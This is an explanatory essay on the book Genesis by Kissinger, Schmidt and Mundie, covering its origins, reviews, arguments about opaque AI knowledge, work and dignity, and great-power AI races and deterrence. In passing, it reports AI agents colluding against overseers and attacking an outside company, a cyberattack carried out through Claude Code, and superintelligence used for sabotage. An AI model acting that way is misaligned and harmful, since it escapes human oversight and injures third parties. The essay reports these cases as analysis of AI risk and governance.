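# Genesis by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie: its arguments about AI and their reception

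## The book, its authors and how reviewers received it

*Genesis: Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit* examines the long-term consequences of artificial intelligence. Henry Kissinger, US secretary of state under Presidents Nixon and Ford, wrote it with two technology executives, Eric Schmidt, who ran Google, and Craig Mundie, who led research and strategy at Microsoft. Little, Brown and Company published it on 19 November 2024, almost a year after Kissinger died at the age of 100. *Genesis* argues that AI will end humanity's position as the most capable intelligence on Earth. It calls on people to prepare for a time when "we will no longer be the only or even the principal actors" on the planet, according to an advance copy quoted by The Washington Times (2024).

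Readers need four terms to follow the book's argument. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI able to do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. A superintelligence is an AI more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. Alignment means making an AI's aims and conduct fit what people value and intend. In a passage quoted in DigFin's *Genesis*, a review in a financial trade publication, the authors extend the term beyond this technical problem to include "the diplomatic alignment of humans with their fellow humans". Opacity means that people can use an AI's answers although nobody can say how it reached them. Kissinger returned to opacity in almost everything he wrote or said about AI.

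### How Kissinger came to the subject

In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, an essay that The Atlantic published in June 2018, Kissinger recalls that he was about to skip the session on AI at a conference on transatlantic issues. He stayed because the speaker was describing a program that had learned the board game Go by playing against itself. The conference was the Bilderberg meeting, an annual private gathering of politicians, executives and academics from Europe and North America. Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, had talked him into attending the lecture.

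The lecture more likely took place in 2015 than in 2016. TIME's *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade* gives the year as 2016, as did Kissinger himself at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2019, according to The Tech's *Henry Kissinger speaks at College of Computing celebration* (2019). But the Atlantic essay places the lecture "three years ago" and some months before the victories of AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. The 2016 Bilderberg meeting was in June, too late to match that account. The organisers of the June 2015 meeting listed AI as a topic, as DW's *Ripe for conspiracy theorists?* (2015) reported. Digital Journal's *Never mind the G7 or Davos, it's Bilderberg time* named both Kissinger and Schmidt among the guests, and Truthdig's *What We Know (and Don't Know) About This Year's Bilderberg Meeting*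 noted that a DeepMind vice-president would also attend.

Schmidt also invited Kissinger to speak at Google, which Kissinger considered a threat to civilisation because he did not want one organisation to have a monopoly on supplying information. Kissinger told TIME that the visit did not end that fear but did get him interested. Schmidt began holding seminars of four or five people every three or four weeks, and Kissinger joined them.

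The 2018 essay came out of such discussions. In it, Kissinger worries that an AI may misread its instructions because it lacks context, and that AI may change how people think, as it changed Go by playing only to win. He also worries that people may not understand how AI reaches its conclusions. Earlier societies explained the world through religion, reason, history or ideology, and he asks what will become of people who can no longer explain it in terms that mean anything to them. He wanted a presidential commission of eminent thinkers to consider the question.

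The essay's technical passages are weaker. Kissinger writes that AI "establishes its own objectives", yet a few paragraphs later he says that a Go-playing AI has only one purpose, to win, which its programmers chose. The newspaper *The Tech* noted a similar mistake at MIT, where Kissinger marvelled that self-driving cars inch forward at a stoplight without instructions to do so. It pointed out that either programmers had put the behaviour there or the cars had learned it from data on human drivers. Boing Boing (2018) dismissed the essay as poorly argued and years out of date, and reviewers of *Genesis* later made the same complaints. The philosopher Yuk Hui thought the essay deserved a philosophical answer and wrote *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?* (2019).

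In the foreword to *Genesis* (printed in full in the Czech edition; Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt, 2025), Kissinger's biographer Niall Ferguson recalls that *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957) first brought Kissinger fame, and praise from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Ferguson has also found a forgotten paper of January 1968 in which Kissinger told the politician Nelson Rockefeller that computers could help officials who were overwhelmed by information. Kissinger later tried to get such a computer for himself, but the CIA refused. He also compared AI to nuclear weapons himself, telling CBS in May 2023 that he was trying to call attention to AI as he once had to nuclear weapons (Bove, 2023, *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers of A.I.*). But he said in the same interview that in earlier arms races one could form plausible theories about how to prevail,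 whereas AI was "a totally new problem intellectually".

Two publications led directly to *Genesis*. Kissinger wrote the first, *The Age of AI* (2021), with Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, the dean of MIT's college of computing, after the three had met every Sunday afternoon for a year. The political scientist Joseph Nye (2021) read it as a warning that AI will challenge the primacy human reason has had since the Enlightenment. In the second, *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and his diplomatic colleague Graham Allison (2023) turned from philosophy to security. They asked whether AI could erode nuclear deterrence, or enable small groups to make viruses that kill on a scale once possible only for great powers. The article appeared in October 2023, less than seven weeks before Kissinger died.

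### The co-authors and the writing

Both surviving authors have ties to companies that build AI. Schmidt discloses an investment in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in *Why Kissinger Worried About AI*, a November 2025 essay for TIME. CSIS's *Book Launch* (2024), an event announcement from the Washington think tank, lists Mundie as an adviser to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Smith, in *Genesis*, a review on the Times of Israel's blog site, remarks that the authors' interests may influence their optimism. DigFin recommended the book but noted that it doesn't discuss whether the vast spending on AI will pay off, the flood of low-quality machine-made content, or the industry's use of other people's intellectual property. Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, might have had the most to say about these subjects.

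Accounts of how the three men wrote the book differ in emphasis. In *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*, the lawyer and technology writer Ralph Losey cites an interview at the Nixon Foundation in which Schmidt recalled that Kissinger led the writing and editing and finished the last chapter in the week before he died on 29 November 2023. The Washington Times reported that Schmidt and Mundie finished the manuscript after Kissinger's death, honouring his dying request. In the book's memorial note, Schmidt and Mundie describe frequent meetings during his last year and present their task as completing what he had begun. These accounts are compatible if Kissinger left a draft of every chapter and the other two revised it. Schmidt and Mundie cannot have had long to finish the book, since Ferguson dated his foreword July 2024 and the first trade review appeared that August.

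Eleanor Runde also contributed to the text, and the title page credits her as "with Eleanor Runde". She had earlier done research for Kissinger's consulting firm, according to Lawfare's *Eleanor Runde*.

The title page does not say who wrote which parts, though some readers have tried to work it out. Ferguson attributes the optimism to Schmidt and Mundie and the warnings to Kissinger. In *Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit*, a review for the journal American Diplomacy, Coleman writes that Kissinger hopes for rules like the nuclear non-proliferation treaties, while his co-authors doubt that such agreements can keep up. Ferguson knew Kissinger's work well and may be right, but all three men put their names to the whole book, and Coleman cites no passage to support his division.

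*Genesis* (Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt, 2024) has eight chapters in three parts with biblical titles. "In the Beginning" covers discovery, the brain and reality, and "The Four Branches" covers politics, security, prosperity and science. "The Tree of Life" has a single chapter, "Strategy", which takes up 30 of the 218 pages. In it, the authors pose the question they think must define human strategy: "Will we become more like them, or will they become more like us?" (pp. 184–185, quoted in Losey).

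### The reviews

American book-trade reviewers were unenthusiastic. Publishers Weekly's 2024 review called the book "warmed-over", complained that it offers "precious little in the way of evidence", and concluded that it adds nothing significant to the conversation on AI. Library Journal's review similarly complained that the first part gives no persuasive or scientific argument for presenting AI as an unstoppable force that most people will soon fail to comprehend. Kirkus Reviews was kinder, describing the book as "Astute if often oddball insights".

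The passages that reviewers quote support the complaint about evidence. At important points the authors write "we believe" or "to us it seems likely". Losey takes "we believe" to mean that they had discussed a matter at length, which is probably true, but agreement among three people is not evidence. Kirkus Reviews and Smith both repeat the book's figure that the average AI supercomputer is 120 million times faster than the human brain, but this means little until somebody says what counts as one step of processing in a brain.

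Some speculation is unavoidable in a book about machines that did not yet exist. DigFin considered it a merit. It had found *The Age of AI* worthy but short of imagination, and was glad that *Genesis* takes the arrival of superintelligence as given. This is a better reply to the criticism that the book is warmed-over than to the criticism about its evidence, because a reader can accept the speculation and still want to know why the authors favour one scenario over another.

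Reviewers disagreed about the book's style. DigFin found it engaging and readable in a few hours, while Losey found it short but hard going. Bayesian Investor was the most exasperated. *Book review* (2024), a blog post that also ran on LessWrong, a forum much concerned with AI risk, called the book "frustrating", its prose "peculiarly alien", and its treatment of AI's dangers abstract and vague.

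The same *Book review* judged the descriptions of current AI to be the book's weakest part. The authors predict, for example, that machine intelligence will at some point feel eerily like that of animals. The reviewer thought this plausible for the best systems of around 2021 or 2022 but out of date by the end of 2024, and blamed the long gap between Kissinger's writing and publication. The New York Journal of Books review, *Genesis*, praised the book's ambition but also said that events might have overtaken some of its scenarios. Schmidt later listed what had changed since autumn 2024: models trained to reason step by step, agents that carry out tasks on their own, and powerful models that anyone can download and modify.

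Those changes also count against one of the hostile reviews. In August 2024, Publishers Weekly objected that Genesis gives too little attention to AI's "well-documented limitations". OpenAI released its first reasoning models the following month, and by November 2025 Anthropic had reported a large-scale cyberattack that its Claude Code tool had carried out with minimal human intervention. The book's description of current AI was soon outdated, but its authors were right not to rely heavily on what AI could not yet do.

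Bayesian Investor values the book for who wrote it. Genesis refers without criticism to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known writers on the danger of superintelligence, and Kissinger's reputation may lead some political and military leaders to take such people more seriously. The book could have this influence even if every criticism of its reasoning is correct.

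The authors' reputation can also make reviewers less careful. In *Genesis*, a favourable review in India's Business Standard, Balakrishnan (2024) reasons that anything by three such experienced authors must be wise. The review then dates Kissinger's contribution to 2018, the year of the Atlantic essay, and credits the authors with two sentences from Ferguson's foreword. New York Journal of Books found a similar problem in the book itself, where deference to Kissinger's legacy "sometimes blunts critical interrogation".

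The endorsements deserve less weight than any of the reviews. Barnes & Noble prints twelve of them beneath the Publishers Weekly notice, and at least half come from people close to the authors or their industry. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which Mundie advises. Bill Gates co-founded Microsoft, Satya Nadella runs it, and Mustafa Suleyman heads its AI division. James Manyika is an executive at Google, and Graham Allison was Kissinger's co-author. Nadella writes that the book's questions are best answered by "placing intelligent tools and technologies in the hands of people", and Microsoft sells such tools. Tattered Cover's *Genesis*, a bookshop's listing for the November 2025 paperback, describes the book as a New York Times bestseller. Reviews continued to appear in 2025, including Trevor Quirk's in The Hedgehog Review, which Bunk's *Genesis* records, and Lockhart's *Genesis* (2025) in the journal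 International Affairs.

Readers disagreed about whether the book is hopeful. The Washington Times called its message "bracing", and Kirkus called its thoughts "unsettling". Connecticut Public used the same word in the headline of an interview with Schmidt, *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025). Ferguson counts six scenarios for the race to superintelligence and finds none of them inviting. Yet Schmidt says the authors felt "fundamentally optimistic", and Balakrishnan reports that they end by telling readers they must meet the new age with optimism. The book's last sentence, on page 218, is more guarded: "With sober optimism, we may meet its genesis."

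How hopeful the book seems depends on the chapter, since the promises of abundance are in "Prosperity" and the arms race is in "Security". The hope is also conditional on alignment. According to The Washington Times, the authors would prefer that no AGI surpassing human intellect emerge at all unless it is properly aligned. None of the reviewers reports the authors estimating how likely proper alignment is.

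## What the book says AI will do to human knowledge, work and identity

*Genesis* argues that AI will give correct answers that nobody can explain, and that people will get used to accepting them. Because AI will also make better choices than people do, the book expects citizens and rulers to let it decide for them. Meanwhile, it will create such abundance that nobody needs to work. The book then asks what would still be distinctively human about people who lived this way. Some of these claims are much better supported than others.

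### Answers without explanations

Kissinger had made the argument about knowledge before. *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, a Wall Street Journal essay he wrote with Schmidt and Huttenlocher, warned of "a gap between human knowledge and human understanding". One of his examples came up in 2021 at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology*, where the audience heard how MIT researchers had set out to search 100 million compounds for a new antibiotic. One neural network proposed candidates, and another graded them by how much they differed from existing drugs. The result appeared to work very well, but Kissinger added that the researchers "didn't know why".

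*Genesis* generalises from such cases. Its starting point, according to survival8's *The Brain (Chapter 2)* (2026), an anonymous blogger's summary, is that in modern science anyone who claims to know something is expected to show how they found it out, so that others can repeat the work. An AI can supply the finding without the reasoning. Publishers Weekly quotes the authors' fear that this could bring back "a premodern acceptance of unexplained authority". The longer passage in Ferguson's foreword shows that they pose this as a question, not a prediction.

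The argument does not distinguish between an answer that nobody can explain and one that nobody can check. Researchers could test the antibiotic on bacteria without knowing why it worked. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it acts, and nobody would call that premodern. The old authorities that Genesis refers to demanded belief in claims that ordinary people could neither explain nor test.

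Mathematics is the clearest case in which people can check an AI's work without having to trust the AI. When an AI writes a proof in a formal language that computers can read, a separate program can confirm that each step follows from the rules of logic. Mathematicians still have to trust that program and make sure that the theorem it checked is the one people wanted proved. The gap between knowledge and understanding may remain, since a correct proof can still give its readers little sense of why the result holds.

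Few other subjects have anything like a proof checker. Nobody can verify in advance an AI's advice on how a rival government will respond to a threat, or replay events afterwards to see whether different advice would have been better. The authors therefore have the most reason to worry about statecraft, which Kissinger knew best, and the least about science, where they develop their argument.

Mundie is less worried about this. He told Worth that human biology "is too complicated for humans, and I think it will always be", and he looks forward to machines that can understand it. In the podcast interview *AI Will Transform the World*, he told Thoman that people do not know how their own brains work either, whereas engineers can watch an AI while it runs and choose its algorithms and training material. That gives engineers some control, but it does little to help a minister find out why the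 machine gave a particular piece of advice.

### Machines that choose better

Genesis imagines a machine that always makes the correct choice. Kirkus Reviews says voters and politicians might resist giving up their freedom to choose, but "autocrats may perk up". In an interview with the American broadcaster NPR, Schmidt connected the idea to the old ideal of the philosopher king, a wise ruler with absolute power. He saw two difficulties with giving an AI a constitution and letting it govern. Somebody has to write the constitution, and human societies run on compromise and tolerate some mistakes and deviance, so if a perfect computer told people what to do, "the people would revolt". He concluded that he preferred democracy.

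*Genesis* also draws on the Spanish conquest of Mexico. In its account, the Aztecs seem to have mistaken the conquistadors for gods, and their emperor met the Spaniards, took their advice and ended up as their hostage. Many historians now think that later writers invented the part about gods, but the comparison doesn't depend on it, because it is about how taking advice can gradually turn into losing control.

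Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie are less clear about how people would behave. Schmidt says they are particularly concerned that people will make AI into a religion or go to war against it. Kissinger had some reason to take the religious possibility seriously. He once asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to let him test the company's latest models, and Amodei told him to come up with a question. Kissinger told the AI to design a new religion that would spread rapidly. According to Losey, Schmidt recalls that the detailed reply first made Kissinger fully understand the power of AI. But worship, war and revolt are all very different from gradually and quietly letting AI make decisions. Different groups might respond in each of these ways, and Genesis gives little reason to expect one response more than another.

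The phrase "correct choice" has a deeper problem. Doctors mostly agree on what makes a diagnosis correct, but voters disagree about what makes a pension system correct because they want different things from it. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie do not regard good and evil as self-evident, according to The Washington Times, so they cannot consistently expect a machine to be right about politics as it can be about a protein. It could only pursue the goals somebody gave it. This makes the remark about autocrats the most convincing part of the argument, because a ruler who sets the machine's goals can present his own preferences as its superior judgement, and its opacity would make him harder to contradict.

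Genesis does support some delegation to AI. In the chapter on security, Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie want AI to help keep the peace between states, because they expect it to be more impartial than people.

The authors' figure of 120 million is meant to show how far machines have pulled ahead. As Smith quotes it, the figure compares a supercomputer's speed with the brain's "processing rate". Neither Smith nor Kirkus Reviews gives a source or a unit for it. One calculation that gives this figure divides a computer chip's 1.2 billion cycles a second by a nerve cell's ten firings a second. If the authors did something like this, they were comparing single parts, which is weak evidence of what a whole computer or brain can do.

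A nerve cell is slow, but the brain has tens of billions of them working at the same time. Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient* gives the example of a tennis player returning a ball. Because so many cells work in parallel, signals from the eye pass through only two or three connections before nerve cells have extracted the ball's position, direction and speed. Comparing the total work that each system does per second would be fairer, but nobody can do this precisely. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* explains that the number of operations a brain performs is unclear because nobody knows in detail how it represents its computations. Estimating how much information travels between brain cells is easier, but that measures communication rather than computation.

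The size of the machine's lead depends greatly on what is measured. Smith also quotes Bill Gates, who writes that a signal in the brain moves at 1/100,000th of the speed of a signal in a chip, which makes the lead 1,200 times smaller than the book's figure does. Speed is useful because a faster system can try out more hypotheses, but survival8 notes that thinking quickly does not necessarily mean thinking wisely. The supercomputers of 2024 had not outclassed people at every intellectual task, as they would have if the ratio measured intelligence.

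### Life without necessary work

*Genesis* says that AI "could conceivably be harnessed" to give humanity a new baseline of wealth and well-being (p. 148, quoted in Losey). It mentions cheap synthetic substitutes for oil and gas, and Ferguson quotes a passage expressing the hope that living standards could become more equal regardless of race, sex, nationality or birthplace. Mundie told Thoman that within 30 to 50 years there will be no technological reason for today's problems with energy, food and climate to persist. He also expects that robots will eventually be able to take over most kinds of physical work. He said people might still choose to compete and fight, but scarcity would no longer force them to.

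Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie worry that in this future a large share of humanity could become "primarily passive consumers of AI-generated content". They do not see the loss of paid work as the issue, because some people already have what they want without working: "We call them the rich and the retired" (p. 158). They think adjusting to abundance will probably be a transitional problem. They expect some people to feel robbed of their main source of fulfilment at first, but say that human instinct will lead them to new pursuits and that they may go on working "for pleasure and pride" (p. 159).

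Kirkus Reviews suggests that readers may be puzzled by the talk of a golden age without poverty, inequality or the need to work. The reviewer found ingenious solutions in the long discussion of leisure but thought the subject hardly controversial. However, the discussion relies on a doubtful comparison with rich and retired people. Rich people have money, and usually status and connections as well. Retired people have typically worked for decades, and they live on savings or pensions in a society that thinks they have earned their rest. Neither group shows how a 22-year-old who had never found a job and had no income would fare. Genesis partly recognises this, since its optimism depends on societies first setting up "the needed systems for distribution, connection, participation, and education". Smith reports one such proposal, to distribute units of the wealth that AI models generate.

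If employers give AI the work they once gave beginners, some young people could lose their chance of a career well before the abundance arrives, and before any government has built a system for sharing it.

### More like them, or more like us

People who feel that machines are overtaking them might try to catch up by changing themselves. This possibility underlies the central question of *Genesis*, whether people will become more like machines or machines more like people. *Genesis* describes two possible relationships. In coexistence, humans and AI live side by side and remain distinct. In coevolution, each changes the other, which can go as far as physical or genetic alteration of humans.

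In passages that The Washington Times quotes, Genesis says engineers are already working on "tighter human fusion with machines". One example is the brain-computer interface, a device that reads the brain's electrical signals and uses them to carry out a task. The book also considers a more drastic course, in which a society breeds a hereditary line of people designed to work well with AI.

*Genesis* calls extreme human self-redesign "generally undesirable" (p. 190) for several reasons. Humanity could split into separate lines, "some infinitely more powerful than others". People whose mental powers came from AI could become biologically and psychologically dependent on a "foreign" intelligence. A biological upgrade might also leave people more limited than before. The book therefore argues for making machines more like humans while humans still can, which raises the problem of how to give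 machines human values.

Some readers took away the opposite message. Smith concludes that people must continue to merge with AI or become obsolete. In *Artificial intelligences may soon become 'principal actors on our planet'*, a religious critique for All Israel News, the evangelical writer Jacob Leonard Rosenberg accuses Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie of wanting to become like God by merging with god-like machines. He reads their good wishes for "our species' gigantic project" as an endorsement of merging, but in The Washington Times, which he cites, the phrase appears in a discussion of how to align AI.

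*Genesis* contributes to this confusion. It foresees a *Homo technicus*, a human who lives in symbiosis with machines, and warns only against "premature coevolution". Mundie also describes coexistence as the present state and coevolution as the eventual direction. So the book seems to argue that humans should not merge with machines yet. But its main objections to merging don't depend on timing. A species divided into unequal lines would be just as divided in a hundred years, and dependence on a foreign intelligence would probably grow. To justify waiting rather than refusing, the book would have to explain what will have changed by the time coevolution is no longer premature.

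Bayesian Investor raises a different objection. The reviewer reads Genesis as cautiously optimistic that brain-computer interfaces will help humans and AI live in symbiosis, and infers that Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie either overestimate the implants or underestimate how fast AI is advancing. Underestimating AI would be the more damaging mistake, because implants need surgery and years of trials while developers release new models every few months, so the human half of any partnership would contribute less and less. This is a good argument for the book's own preference for changing the machines.

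### Dignity and literary characters

If machines are to become more like people, somebody has to say what matters about people, and *Genesis* proposes to start by defining dignity. Kissinger had personal reasons to care about dignity. In April 1945, as a 21-year-old American soldier, he helped liberate the Ahlem concentration camp near Hanover, and wrote that the prisoners "barely looked human". Losey connects this experience with Kissinger's lifelong attachment to Immanuel Kant, who held that nobody may use a person merely as a means to an end.

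Technology Reading Note's *Defining Humanity* (2025), a blog post, reprints the full passage. *Genesis* calls for a shared definition of dignity because without one people could not agree on when someone is using AI to violate it, or on whether an AI might itself possess it. The book tentatively defines dignity as a quality of creatures who are born vulnerable and mortal, and therefore live with insecurity and fear, but who "can and do exercise their freedom" to choose what they conceive as good over what they conceive as evil. On this definition, people who passively let a machine make all their choices are neglecting their dignity, and the book says that we may expect or even demand that humans keep using their power of conscious choice.

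Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie admit that their definition of dignity is imperfect. It might exclude a patient who is conscious but unresponsive, so they suggest adding that dignity, "once won", does not depart. This would cover the patient, but not a newborn baby or anyone whose disability has always prevented moral choice, because they have never won it. Genesis also recommends dignity partly because it appears in international political agreements. The best known of these, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, treats dignity as something all human beings have from birth. Genesis makes dignity an achievement instead, and so gives up the feature that makes it useful for protecting the weak.

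AI probably cannot have dignity as *Genesis* defines it, since it isn't born, does not die, feels no fear and has no inclinations of its own. Near-future AIs may tell jokes and express emotions, but *Genesis* says people should treat them "philosophically, like literary characters". Hamlet, for example, is a special combination of words. He feels nothing and "has no freedom to make a new choice" because he is trapped in his play.

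Bayesian Investor dismisses this as a confused mixture of poor moral reasoning and "limited understanding of where AI is headed", without going into detail. The comparison to Hamlet is right in one respect, since a machine's description of its fear is no more proof of fear than Hamlet's speeches are. But it fails on choice, because an AI agent, unlike Hamlet, meets situations that nobody scripted and picks one action over another. Mundie told Thoman that machines are acquiring agency, which he defined as the ability to make one's own decisions and act on them, and he called AI a new species.

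The comparison is also hard to reconcile with page 205, a page or two earlier, where *Genesis* allows that an AI with enough faculties might become "a being of dignity", or might belong to a separate and "similarly dignified category" that deserves equal treatment. Smith quotes another passage in which the book's authors expect machines to develop "a rudimentary self-consciousness" in time. Publishers Weekly objects that only faith in technological progress supports the claim that machines could become sentient, and nothing the reviewers quote answers the objection.

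Reading the literary characters as the AIs of the near future and the dignified beings as AIs that might come later does not reconcile the passages. The definition of dignity requires birth and mortality, and no increase in a machine's faculties would supply either. An AI that reasoned about right and wrong, made its own choices and could suffer would still fail this test, and Genesis suggests no other for deciding whether it belongs in the separate category.

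## Rivalry between great powers and the proposals for managing it

People will need time to decide what they value about themselves and what they might owe to machines, and rivalry between states may not leave them enough. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie (2024) explain why in *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay that shares text with the book's chapter on security. They expect AI to create a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make its rivals less safe, so they respond in kind.

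### Why states would race

The argument starts with a government that expects to get a superintelligence first. It might first want to make sure that nobody else got one, and it would assume that its rival was thinking the same way. It could act without going to war. The computer worm Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, reportedly ruined a fifth of Iran's uranium centrifuges. A superintelligence could sabotage a rival's AI programme in a similar way and hide its tracks far better. It could also flood the rival's media with disinformation alarming enough to turn the public against AI research.

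Governments would struggle to tell how far ahead or behind their rivals they were. Companies already train their largest models on networks cut off from the internet, and they could later move the work into bunkers, stop publishing research or publish false research. Bigger models aren't always better, and a single breakthrough could reverse who is ahead. Kissinger and colleagues conclude that leaders who couldn't trust their intelligence reports would assume the worst and put speed and secrecy before safety.

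Secrecy can fail, however, as one of the book's own examples shows. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on atomic fission. They had stopped in order to hide their work, but Flyorov correctly inferred from the silence that the United States was building a bomb. Governments can also test any model that a foreign company releases, though they know much less about the models that companies keep to themselves.

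The possibility of sudden breakthroughs also weakens the case for racing, because a state that is behind might still overtake the leading one. But frightened political leaders may not see it that way, and a state that used its superintelligence to sabotage everyone else could keep them behind permanently.

### A two-state example

The argument can be illustrated with invented numbers that are not from *Genesis*. Two states each choose between racing to build a superintelligence and holding back. If only one races, it gets there first and scores 10, while the other scores 0. If both make the same choice, they stay level and score 5 each. The table lists State A's score first.

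| | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 10 |
| **State A races** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

State A does better by racing, whatever State B does. Racing gives A 10 instead of 5 if B holds back, and 5 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race.

Suppose that two racing states cut corners, and that this creates a 10% chance of a disaster in which each scores −20. A mutual race is now worth only 2.5 to each on average (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20). Both would do better if both held back, but racing is still each state's best choice, because 2.5 is more than the 0 it would score by coming second. A state would prefer to come second only if the chance of disaster rose above 20%. A government that thought second place as bad as the disaster would race unless disaster were certain.

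Inspections can change this. Suppose the two states agree to hold back, and inspectors have some chance of catching a cheat early enough for the other state to join the race. A state that cheats scores 10 if it escapes the inspectors and can expect 2.5 if they catch it, while keeping the agreement scores 5. Cheating is the worse choice once the inspectors' chance of success is above two in three. But if racing carried no risk of disaster, even perfect inspectors could not make cheating worse than keeping the agreement, because a state they caught would still draw level and score 5. Stable restraint therefore requires both states to believe that a race is dangerous and to be able to check on each other.

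Deciding how much verification is enough is a political judgment. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that by early 1963 the Soviet Union had offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty that government would tolerate. The negotiations failed, and the treaty that followed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that would have required on-site inspections.

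Daley then imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every AI training run above a certain amount of computation. Inspectors could compare data-centre records with lists of chips, and some chips could prove how their owners had used them. But the more inspectors see, the more they learn about secrets that a rival could exploit. A limit on computation would also miss a small model that outperformed larger ones, a possibility that Kissinger and colleagues raise themselves. A state confident of winning, and of staying ahead afterwards, would have no reason to accept monitoring.

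### War over machines, and what might replace states

Kissinger and colleagues think that if the race led to war, people might not be the main targets. AI would direct swarms of drones with great speed and precision, and data centres would be more likely than territory to provoke an attack. One side would surrender when it could no longer protect its machines, so war might kill fewer people and still be no less decisive.

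This hope is fragile because data centres often share a power grid with homes and hospitals, so an attack on one could harm many people who live nowhere near it. The essay also gives a reason to expect the opposite, which is that people stop fighting when they can no longer bear the pain, but an AI feels none. The authors write that a chess program could play on "to the very last pawn" if nobody had told it how the game ends.

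Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie are also unsure that states would still be in charge. The modern sovereign state dates only from the seventeenth century. Companies that own AI could form alliances and take over some of the work of governments. If powerful models spread freely, small groups could use them to run their own affairs and defend themselves. Religious communities, some of which have outlasted every state in history, might come to matter more to people than nationality. These groups would all compete for the loyalty of individual users rather than for land.

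The essay offers these as possibilities and doesn't say how likely they are. In 2026 companies had influence, but governments still set the terms. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia and Tim Cook of Apple were expected at a state dinner for President Xi Jinping in September. Yet AI chips already licensed for sale to China were still not reaching China. The book's remedies also depend on states, since only states could sign and enforce them.

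### Licences, a protocol and machine mediators

One remedy in *Genesis* (pp. 120–136) is a supranational body that would license the facilities that produce AI, refine the data and regulate how the systems operate. The Spectator's *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI* (2025) calls the book most interesting when it imagines such cooperation, but asks how the body would make its members comply. The reviewer also asks whether members would automatically share in AI's benefits even if they wanted to use AI to suppress dissent.

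The International Atomic Energy Agency is the nearest existing model for an AI agency. It helps even repressive governments with civil nuclear technology and inspects how they use it, because it puts preventing the spread of bombs ahead of choosing respectable partners. An AI agency could do the same, but with a greater risk of abuse, because a government can turn ordinary civilian AI against its own citizens far more easily than a power station. Enforcement is the harder problem, because the nuclear inspectors report violations to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any punishment. An AI agency built in the same way could punish almost any other state, but not these two, which are the most likely to build a superintelligence.

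*Genesis* also proposes that the United States and China agree on a protocol for jointly managing AI's dangers. The Spectator doubts that other states would accept a subordinate position forever. The nuclear precedent is more encouraging, since nearly every country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty even though it recognises only five nuclear powers. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal. A few such holdouts could do more damage to an AI agreement if they hosted large numbers of chips, and Daley notes that a real monitoring system would need other countries with large numbers of chips to cooperate.

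The most unusual proposal is to let several superior AIs balance one another and mediate between people. Kissinger and colleagues compare this to a bitter divorce, in which each side would rather trust a neutral mediator than the other. They also hope that an AI would find settlements no human had thought of. But unlike a divorce mediator, who can be independent of both spouses, an AI mediator would come from a company in a particular country, and the other side would have good reason to worry about how that company had trained it.

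Balance is no easier to guarantee. The essay credits the relative stability of the system of states partly to the "inherent equality of the players", but rival AIs might be very unequal. They might also cooperate against the people overseeing them, in which case having several AIs would no longer be a safeguard. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported that AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated and joined in an attack on an outside company.

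### Schmidt turns to deterrence

On 18 November 2024, the day before *Genesis* appeared, Schmidt discussed it at Harvard with Graham Allison. Schmidt's recommendations on regulating AI drew heavily on the Cold War, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*. Four months later, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also drew on the Cold War in *Superintelligence Strategy*, arguing that states can deter one another from seeking sole control of superintelligence by threatening sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a supplier of training data.

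They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin by spying on a rival's project. If the project looked dangerous, the state could secretly corrupt the training data or the model, and then move on to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants. Missile strikes on data centres would come later, and threats against targets unrelated to AI would come last. They believe this deterrence already exists, because large data centres are so hard to protect. Putting one underground could take three to five times as long as building it normally and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

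To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to make clear in advance which actions would bring which response, and they want large data centres placed far from cities. They also suggest that AI inspectors could examine a site and report only whether it was breaking the rules, which would ease the conflict between checking and secrecy that worries Daley. They intend the standoff to buy time for such measures, not to last for decades.

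In the two-state example, once the chance of disaster is above 20%, a state that catches its rival cheating does better to come second than to join the race, so its threat to race would not be credible. It could still threaten to disable the rival's project through sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million for the danger that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

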